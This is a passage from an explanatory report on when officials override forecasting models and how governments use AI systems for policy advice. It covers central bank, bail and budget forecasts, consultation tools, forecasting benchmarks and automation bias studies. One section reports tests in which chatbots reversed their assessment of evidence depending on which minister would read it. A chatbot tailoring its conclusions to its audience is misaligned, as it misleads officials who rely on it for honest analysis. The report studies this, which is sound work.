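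In *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012), Ellison and Sargent argue that the Romers misunderstood what the policymakers were doing. A careful policymaker may want a decision that works tolerably well even if the staff's model is wrong, and so may plan for the worst case. If the committee's forecasts describe that case, it makes no sense to compare their accuracy with that of the staff's best guess. They show with a simple model of the economy that this reading could explain the Romers' results.

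Later data only partly support this defence. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* made 142 comparisons for the years 2007 to 2017. The policymakers' median inflation forecast was higher than the staff's in 75 per cent of them and lower in only two. Their unemployment forecast was also above the staff's more often than below it. But inflation was below the Fed's 2 per cent target for much of that period, so a higher forecast was hardly the worst case. The policymakers' growth forecasts were above the staff's about as often as below.

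Brookings found the two groups almost equally accurate over those years, with errors that tended to occur together. In December 2015, for example, the policymakers expected inflation of 1.6 per cent in 2016 and the staff expected 1.2 per cent. It was 1.7 per cent, so the policymakers were closer. Equal accuracy is better for the policymakers than the Romers' result, but it doesn't settle whether they add anything, since people who mostly copy a forecast will be about as accurate as its source.

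Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and that they helped most when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, extended the Romers' data to 2017 and added what the policymakers said. They used software to measure how gloomy the transcripts of 77 meetings and the staff's written reports were, and how much they discussed risk. They then tested whether these measures helped to predict unusually good or bad results as well as average ones. The policymakers' discussion helped to predict extreme outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment. For inflation, both their discussion and their numerical forecasts improved the predictions.

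This suggests that policymakers sometimes notice dangers that a single number leaves out. The evidence is fairly thin even with 40 years of transcripts, because severe recessions are rare and there are many ways to measure worry in a transcript.

The dispute bears on how the Fed should publish its forecasts. The Fed keeps its staff forecast secret for about five years. In June 2026, Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* described a proposal by former Fed chair Ben Bernanke to publish a single staff baseline forecast with explicit alternative scenarios. Policymakers could then say which scenario worried them without adjusting the forecast.

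### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Companies offer much larger samples. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. A computer made a statistical forecast of demand for each product, and managers could then change it.

In three of the four companies, managers' changes improved the forecasts on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. A likely reason is that a manager who makes a large change usually knows something specific, such as a planned sales promotion, whereas many small changes are just tinkering. Managers who lowered a forecast were also much more likely to improve it than those who raised it. Those who raised a forecast more often moved it in the wrong direction, which suggests they were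 too optimistic about sales.

Managers find out within weeks whether a change was right, but a minister who overrides the estimate for a ten-year reform doesn't, so overrides may help less in government than they did on average in the three companies. The harm from small, hopeful adjustments seems more likely to carry over, because ministers have at least as much reason as managers to be hopeful.

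### Judges who depart from a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). A computer program scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for those with the highest risk of a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges can ignore the recommendation. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the program would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

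A judge may override the program because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so their behaviour if released is unknown. The researchers estimated it using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants see 14 per cent of those released miss court or face a new arrest, and judges who release 90 per cent see 15 per cent do so (invented figures). Extending that trend suggests a rate of 16 per cent if the court released everyone in the group.

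At the release rates the judges chose, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the program. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The good judges had similar experience and politics to the weaker ones, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the program about equally often and used its information in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone else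 on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

These findings hold up under several definitions of misconduct, but they depend on extending the line correctly. The setting also made it hard to beat a computer, because judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing typically lasted less than five minutes. A minister usually has more time and more advisers.

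Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

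### Governments' own budget forecasts

Finance ministries seldom publish a model's forecast next to the minister's preferred version, so researchers look for forecast errors that are consistently in one direction. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments forecast better budgets and faster growth than they got, and the gap was larger for longer-range forecasts.

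| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Growth too optimistic by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Frankel also found that when growth was one percentage point lower than forecast, the budget balance was worse by about half a per cent of GDP. At that rate, over-optimistic growth forecasts would explain all of the error in one-year budget forecasts but only about 60 per cent of the error in three-year ones. American and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of the countries' actual deficits, so both governments were repeatedly forecasting that their deficits would disappear.

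An average error of this kind doesn't prove that ministers interfered. Forecasters may have been surprised, as nearly everyone was by the financial crisis of 2008. Frankel adds that a budget forecast may describe a plan that the government then fails to carry out. One of his main examples is also weaker than it looks, since the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which wasn't promoting a tax cut, projected almost the same surplus as the White House in 2001.

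The pattern of the errors is stronger evidence of bias. Governments were more optimistic during booms, when forecasting continued growth allowed them to avoid spending cuts. Euro countries, which had promised to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, made even more biased forecasts than other countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above the limit forecast every year that they would get back under it. Bad luck wouldn't be expected to cause larger errors where a rule rewarded them.

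In Chile, by contrast, independent expert panels have since 2000 estimated the long-run trends that the budget rule depends on. Frankel reports that Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic, even in the boom of 2002 to 2007, and that its government saved enough to increase spending when the world recession came. On average, the government underestimated the next year's growth by 0.8 percentage points. But this is one country, and the price of copper, its main export, rose sharply during the boom, so some of the apparent caution may have been luck.

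Studies of more countries find that independent bodies help, but the evidence is clearer for smaller errors than for less optimism. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) compared 27 EU countries before and after they set up a fiscal council, a public body that produces or checks budget forecasts. Allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year, they estimate that a council cuts the typical error in forecasts of the budget before interest payments by about one per cent of GDP, or two thirds of the average error, though the estimate is imprecise. They found only weak evidence that councils make forecasts less optimistic, and none that they make growth forecasts more accurate. Stricter budget rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts, as Frankel's results would suggest.

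Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, study a larger sample of 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, which set up independent bodies at different times. They find that growth forecasts improved within two years, and revenue and spending forecasts after four to five. The delay fits their explanation that governments gradually change their behaviour once someone regularly checks their numbers. It also makes it less likely that the gains are just a return to normal after a crisis, though governments ready to accept a watchdog may have been improving anyway.

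Independent forecasters may also pick up a government's political bias. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made some of the same kinds of errors as governments in forecasting the deficits of 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007. Merola and Pérez suggest that the agencies' staff relied on governments for inside information and absorbed the bias that came with it.

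### The 1996 welfare law

The best-known case in which a president went ahead despite a model's warning seems at first to show that the model was wrong. In July 1996 the Urban Institute used its TRIM2 model to estimate that a welfare bill passed by the House would push 2.6 million people into poverty, including 1.1 million children. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (1996), a Washington research group that works on programmes for poor families, said that the institute had used conservative assumptions and that the estimates would change little for the final bill. President Clinton, who had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar expected effect on child poverty, signed the final bill on 22 August.

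The law ended Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the law gave states a fixed grant instead, restricted benefits for legal immigrants, changed food stamps and increased funding for child care. It also required many recipients to work and limited most families to five years of federally funded aid.

On the Census Bureau's official measure, the number of children in poverty then fell from 14.5 million (20.5 per cent of children) in 1996 to 11.6 million (16.2 per cent) in 2000. Supporters of the law could point to a decline of 2.9 million where critics had warned of an increase of 1.1 million.

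But the Urban Institute had estimated how much higher child poverty would be with the law than without it. If its estimate was exactly right, the number of poor children would have fallen by about 4 million without the law, instead of the 2.9 million in the official record. To judge the model, a researcher has to work out how much of the decline came from other causes, at least two of which were large.

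The economy was booming. Unemployment fell from 5.4 per cent in 1996 to 4.0 per cent in 2000, and wages at the bottom rose. Child poverty had already been falling for three years when Clinton signed the law, from 22.7 per cent in 1993. The decline sped up afterwards, from about 0.7 percentage points a year to 1.1, but economic growth sped up too.

Congress had also made work pay better by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up the wages of low earners. The expansion passed in 1993 and took full effect in 1996, raising the maximum credit for a family with two children from $1,511 to $3,556. The official poverty measure counts only cash income before tax, so it reflects the credit only through the earnings of parents who went to work because of it. It also excludes food stamps, and therefore part of what poor families lost under the law.

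The reform probably pushed poverty in both directions, since many mothers left welfare and found jobs while some families lost benefits without replacing the income. Jeffrey Grogger (2003) tried to separate the causes by comparing families with children of different ages, since a time limit matters less to a mother whose youngest child will soon be too old to qualify. He attributed about an eighth of the fall in welfare use since 1993, and about 7 per cent of the rise in employment among families headed by women, to time limits. He found no significant effect of the limits on those families' incomes, and concluded that the tax credit may have been the most important policy behind the rise in work. This is evidence against the view that the law caused most of the fall in poverty. It doesn't test the 1.1 million estimate, which covered the whole bill, including the cuts to food stamps and to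 immigrants' benefits.

Congress also changed the law after the institute had modelled it, restoring some benefits to legal immigrants in 1997 and 1998. The fixed grants were unexpectedly generous for a few years, because states received the same money while the number of families on welfare fell sharply.

The case therefore proves less than either side has claimed. It shows that the law didn't stop child poverty from falling during a strong boom, as some opponents had feared it would. It doesn't show whether the model was right or whether Clinton foresaw something it missed. He could reasonably think that more mothers would find work than the analysts assumed, and most states had already been experimenting with stricter welfare rules. But nobody could count on the boom, so it isn't evidence of good judgment.

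### Knowledge or wishful thinking

Officials have the best case for overruling a model when they know a specific fact that it leaves out. Scoring rules exclude some of these facts. For example, CBO had to count the premiums from CLASS, a long-term care insurance program, without accounting for the program's poor prospects.

Officials also have good reason to overrule a model when the economy or an institution has started to work differently, because analysts build models from past behaviour. CBO's forecast for hospital payments in 1983 failed partly because hospitals across the country didn't react as those in New Jersey had. Binder and Wetzel's finding that policymakers help most in bad or uncertain times fits this explanation. But officials also claim that things have changed when they haven't. A finance ministry that treats a boom as the new normal is claiming that the economy has changed,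 and in Frankel's data such claims were usually too hopeful.

Whether an override benefits the person making it is one clue to its accuracy. European governments and sales managers both erred towards the outcomes they wanted. A finance minister who forecasts lower revenue than the model, and so has less to spend, is probably more credible than one who forecasts higher revenue. This is only a clue, since a minister may also want a low forecast to justify cuts.

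A record of past overrides would be better evidence, but ministers rarely stay long enough to build one. The judges in the bail study heard about 600 cases each on average, and the researchers still couldn't reliably tell which judges were good. A finance minister presents one or two budgets a year, so even one with excellent judgment couldn't use the results to rule out luck.

### When the disagreement is about values

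All of these tests assume that the official and the model are predicting the same thing. Bail judges are a good subject because the law in that city required them to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. Judges who sentence convicted criminals may also consider punishment, mercy and the harm to the victim. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-risk offenders and shorter ones to low-risk offenders, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They attribute this partly to the judges' discretion. We can't tell from the reoffending rate whether a judge who gave a young offender a short sentence despite a high score predicted badly or thought that young people deserve another chance.

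Officials may overrule a model because they doubt its prediction, or because their values lead them to a different conclusion even if they accept the prediction. Someone could have believed that the 1996 welfare law would make 1.1 million more children poor and supported it anyway, because they thought that parents who can work should have to. Peter Edelman, a senior health department official, cited the same estimate when he explained why he had resigned over the law. Later poverty figures could show that one side had the facts wrong, but they could not settle the disagreement over values.

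Clinton said that the bill had serious flaws, especially its cuts to food stamps and to immigrants' benefits, but that it was the best chance to replace a system he considered broken. That was mostly a judgment about which harms were worth accepting, but he was also predicting that Congress wouldn't soon pass a better bill. Nobody could test that prediction once he had signed.

Politicians have a reason to present a value-based override as a factual one, because it is easier to dispute an estimate than to defend the predicted harm. A minister who rejects an estimate can ask whether they would make the same decision if it were right. If so, the decision rests on the minister's values, and the estimate can stand unchanged while voters judge the choice. Similarly, a finance minister who fears a large deficit more than a large surplus can leave a bigger margin for a bad year without changing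 the forecast.

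## How do governments use AI for policy advice, and how well does it predict?

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives officials predictions, analysis or recommendations on policy. Most current ones are language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write documents. A microsimulation model calculates a reform's cost from household records, but a language model can state a cost without calculating anything, either because its training text contained an estimate or because the number sounds plausible.

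Governments list some of their AI tools in public registers, but other uses are known only through journalists, campaigners or a minister's remark. The table gives the best-documented example of each role in late 2026.

| Role | Example | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising consultations and evidence | Consult, United Kingdom | Confirmed, 38 live consultations | Officials analyse, ministers decide |
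| Drafting rules | Google Gemini, US Department of Transportation | Planned, with one draft reported by a staff member | Department staff and leaders |
| Running or writing simulations | No clear public example behind an official score | None | Scoring offices |
| Predicting a reform's effects | No clear public example behind an official forecast | None | Scoring offices |
| Recommending decisions | Diella, Albania | Announced in 2025 | The prime minister is responsible |

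### Summarising consultations and evidence

Many governments ask the public to comment on proposals before adopting them. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside government, built Consult to sort the written replies into themes. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that the tool was first tested live in February 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation, and has since supported 38 consultations in 10 departments. All central departments are due to get access from 2027. According to the UK government's *Consult* (2026), there is a waiting list until then because demand exceeds capacity.

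Consult got an F1 score of 0.76 in the Scottish test, and Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reports that the department responsible considered this good. An F1 score combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. If Consult did equally well on both, about a quarter of its labels were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the correct ones. Such errors, scattered over thousands of replies, would hardly change which themes were most common. They matter more when a single reply contains the important point, such as an engineer's warning about a safety fault.

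The official record, *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the tool as a first stage. Analysts are supposed to examine the themes further, especially ambiguous ones, and consider other evidence. The Department for Transport (DfT) built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre. DfT's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* reports that the tool has analysed 200,000 responses, and estimates that it costs 50 to 70 per cent less than doing the work by hand. English councils that piloted the PlanAI tool on responses to their local development plans also found it useful but no replacement for planning officers, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

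American agencies do similar work under stricter legal duties, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to a significant comment. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* summarises an August 2026 news report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to categorise comments. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that an agency may be unable to check a summary of thousands of comments without reading them all again. He suggests testing the tools on consultations that staff have already analysed. AI may also write the comments. Skerry (2026) recounts in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, that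 Southern California's regional air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

The influence of general-purpose chatbots is harder to trace. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a study for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the British civil service's own chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users sending 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. It adds that the government was winding Redbox down by October, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. The message count shows heavy use, but not what officials asked or whether the answers affected any policy.

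Marsh's group also ran small tests with prompts like those officials might write, keeping the question the same and changing details such as which minister would read the answer. In some cases this reversed the chatbot's assessment of the evidence, even though the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. The tests were too small to show how often this happens. Microsimulation has no close equivalent of this problem, because the intended reader affects the result only if an analyst changes an assumption.

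### Drafting rules

ProPublica reported in January 2026, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest. He had it produce a proposed rule from keywords, but one attendee recalled that the document lacked the legal text. The department's top lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough," and wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

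The records show the department's plan and its aims, but there was much less evidence that it had carried out any of the plan. One staff member who had been briefed on the matter said the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

Other American cases mix confirmed and claimed uses. Ascher notes that the Treasury reported having a tool that can find regulations to rescind and draft the documents to rescind them. An agency's own report is good evidence that a tool exists, but not that it produced a particular rule. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for a time, made much bigger claims about its own tool in an internal presentation. According to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, DOGE claimed that the tool had assessed more than 1,000 regulations at the housing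 department and written all of the consumer finance bureau's deregulation documents. Public Citizen, which opposes the use of AI in rulemaking, says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used SweetREX, a tool that one of its associates pitched to the housing department.

A 2022 law requires American agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but the lists describe tools, not individual rules. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, and readers often can't detect it, according to an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She argues that this lack of disclosure makes it hard to challenge a badly made rule in court. In October 2025 a student advocacy group sued the Department of Education to make it disclose how much it had used AI in rulemaking.

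German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a bill about working pensioners and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He didn't name the tool or say that any of its wording reached the bill.

### Recommending decisions

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with a human-looking avatar, as a minister who would handle public procurement. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a person remains legally answerable for any contract the system recommends.

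Ministers elsewhere use ordinary chatbots to help them think. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with them. He gives a chatbot his thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true only if his chatbot use had nothing to do with his job, which seems unlikely.

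After a request by New Scientist, the British government published seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for wider lists of prompts, calling the requests vexatious. Seven simple questions from one minister are too few to show how ministers in general use chatbots.

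### The American tariff formula of April 2025

The most famous supposed case of a chatbot setting policy is the tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. Under the published formula, officials divided America's goods trade deficit with each country by the value of the goods it imported from that country, then halved the result, with a minimum rate of 10 per cent. The deficit with China was about $295 billion and imports were about $439 billion, a ratio of 67 per cent, so the tariff was 34 per cent.

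The Office of the US Trade Representative published a more elaborate version that also divided by two elasticities, one for how strongly imports respond to prices and one for how much of a tariff reaches import prices. It set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so had no effect on the result. Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the second number should have been about 0.945, which would have cut the calculated rates to roughly a quarter of their size.

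The chatbot's role is inferred. Soon after the announcement, people found that several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked for a simple way to eliminate trade deficits with tariffs, though the answers also included warnings that it was crude. Marsh thinks the administration probably took its method from such an answer but calls the case "admittedly unprovable". A White House official credited the figures to the president's Council of Economic Advisers.

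The resemblance is weak evidence that the formula came from a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is one of the simplest ways to turn a trade deficit into a percentage, so an official could easily have thought of it unaided. Chatbots also learn from what people have written about trade, so an official and a chatbot could have drawn on the same idea. And anyone who tested a chatbot with web access after 2 April had to rule out that it had found the formula in the news. Drafts or prompts from the time could show where the formula came from, but none are public.

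### Forecasting events

The best evidence on whether AI can predict comes from questions about future events, such as whether a central bank will cut rates by June. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for probabilities and then waits to see what happens. It takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases of economic and conflict statistics. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the outcomes can't have been in the systems' training data because nobody knows them when the systems answer.

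ForecastBench grades forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*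 reported that they had probably done so, slightly earlier than projected. The institute calculated that if Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed 41 per cent of the time. It says the results fit equality better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems on newer questions relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

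The other criticism is that ForecastBench gives systems the current market price on market questions, so a system that copied the price would score as well as the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price. None reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The criticism doesn't apply to the database questions, which have no price to copy. A minister with a new proposal usually has no market price either.

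Results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, were less favourable to AI, at least until mid-2025. Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters on the same live questions, using a score where zero means equal performance and a negative number means the bots did worse. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports scores of −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, and −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025. The questions and the professionals could change from quarter to quarter, so the widening gap doesn't show that the bots got worse. The review adds that professionals still led individual bots on the site's current leaderboard.

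The best AI systems now seem to be roughly as good as very good human forecasters at questions of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a typical AI forecaster as a leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. An official who types a question into an ordinary chatbot may therefore get a worse forecast than the leaderboard suggests.

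### When the model has seen the answer

Many studies test AI on past events because it is quicker. These tests are vulnerable to leakage, where the answer was in the model's training data or the model finds it online. For example, if asked to predict how many people would lose insurance after Congress ended the mandate penalty, a current model may answer 8.5 million instead of CBO's original 13 million because its training text included CBO's correction. The model would then seem more accurate than CBO even though it had not made a forecast.

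Telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which compares models with prediction markets, cites research by Li and colleagues from the same year showing that a model given this instruction doesn't behave like one that never had the knowledge. It also cites Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who argue that for economic events before a model's training ended, nobody can tell whether the model is forecasting or remembering. For similar reasons, *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting published claims of AI superiority that are based on resolved questions.

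Official models have a milder form of the same problem. Researchers who predicted the effects of Mexico's school payments already knew the trial's results, but they could keep them out of the model's data. Outsiders usually can't check what text a language model was trained on, so a clean test needs either a future event or an unpublished result.

### Predicting experiments and simulating people

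In a 2024 study, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. In these experiments, researchers show people different texts and compare their answers. Hewitt's team had GPT-4, a model released in 2023, play many different Americans and answer the same questions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. For studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended, the correlation was 0.90, so leakage of the results into the training data can't explain the model's accuracy.

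However, a high correlation means the model was good at telling large effects from small ones. The simulated effects were too large on average, and a budget estimate depends on their actual size. The experiments also measured what people said minutes after reading something, whereas CBO's mistake over the insurance mandate concerned what millions of people did over several years when a penalty applied.

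Simulated survey respondents have a related weakness. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT imitate people with given characteristics and rate social and political groups, then compared its answers with a large American election survey. The average ratings were close, but the simulated people's ratings varied less than real people's, and the relationships between personal characteristics and opinions often differed significantly. Small changes to the prompt's wording altered the answers, and the same prompt gave different answers three months later.

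This matters for predicting reforms because a reform's cost often depends on people who are unlike the average. In the invented benefit example, the score depended on how many households on $14,000 would claim. If every simulated household behaved like a typical one, the simulation would predict too many claims or too few. Both studies used models that are several generations old, and current models may do better.

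### Writing and running microsimulations

A language model can also work on a microsimulation itself, by turning a bill into code or by running an existing simulation and explaining the output. Much of this work is programming, which current models do well. Models have been less reliable at doing the calculations without tools. In mid-2025, TaxCalcBench, a test from the tax software company Column Tax, gave leading models all the information needed for simplified federal tax returns. They calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly, because they misread tax tables, made arithmetical errors and got eligibility wrong. That result is too old to describe current models, but it shows why a language model should run a tested calculator instead of doing the calculations itself.

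Faster coding would not make the hardest parts of a score easier, such as estimating what share of households will claim a benefit that doesn't exist yet. AI could help analysts run many more versions of a model and show how much the results vary, as the TRIM2 experiment did. No published test seems to compare an AI-built microsimulation with an official one on a reform that later took effect.

### Is there a public record on reforms?

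No AI system appears to have a public record of predictions about enacted reforms comparable to a scoring office's. CBO's transparency report of April 2026 lists the work behind such a record. In the previous year, the agency reviewed the accuracy of its deficit, debt and economic forecasts, explained changes from earlier estimates, compared its estimates with outside ones, and published computer code. CBO's record on individual laws is much more limited, as Elmendorf conceded, but anyone can compare its original published score of the Affordable Care Act with later spending.

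In some ways ForecastBench keeps a better record, because it dates and grades every forecast and tests hundreds of systems on a common scale. But it grades predictions of events, while a bill's score predicts the difference the law would make. *The Accuracy Question*, a chapter of Society in Silico, an online book about microsimulation, makes this point about prediction markets, which can't easily answer questions about policies that nobody enacted.

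Developers could still start a partial record of AI forecasts. Before the new Medicaid work requirements begin, for example, a developer could publish a dated forecast of enrolment, along with the exact system and prompt used, and anyone could later compare it with CBO's forecast and the official count.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decisions to AI that is much more capable than they are. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will safely hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that society would want to turn decisions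 over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also expected people to want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control as marketing while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less than their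 statements imply.

Amodei's distinction is less clear for policy advice than for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination. Estimating the revenue from a capital gains tax is a task, but whoever picks the elasticity may determine whether a large rate increase appears to raise money or lose it. If an AI system picks the elasticity and no official examines it, the system has influenced the decision, even though a minister formally makes it.

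## Do officials trust AI advice too much?

An official who accepts an AI system's choice of elasticity without checking it may be trusting the system too much or sensibly using a good adviser. Which is true depends on how often the system is right and what other evidence the official had.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. People may act on bad advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment, as many of the bail judges who overrode a risk score seem to have done. People who show selective adherence follow advice only when it suits them, so the same person can make both mistakes.

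### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, people answer a question, see a machine's advice, and can then change their answer. The researchers make some of the advice wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, uses two common measures for cases in which the person and the AI disagree. One is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and the other is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

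Even a sensible person will sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system is right in 90 per cent of cases, an official working alone is right in 70 per cent, and the official can't tell which cases the system gets wrong. The official does best by always following the advice, and will be wrong one time in ten. These errors aren't automation bias, because the official had no evidence that the advice was wrong. A good test of automation bias therefore gives people separate evidence that contradicts the machine. It also includes a human adviser for comparison, since people may defer to any expert.

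### Dutch civil servants

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments that met both conditions. Participants in the Netherlands acted as members of a school board that had three new teachers and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. All participants read that the score was 95 per cent accurate, but half read that an algorithm had produced it and half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

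The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for others her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed her.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Teacher with Dutch name | Teacher with Moroccan name |
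|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The last two columns include only participants of Dutch descent.

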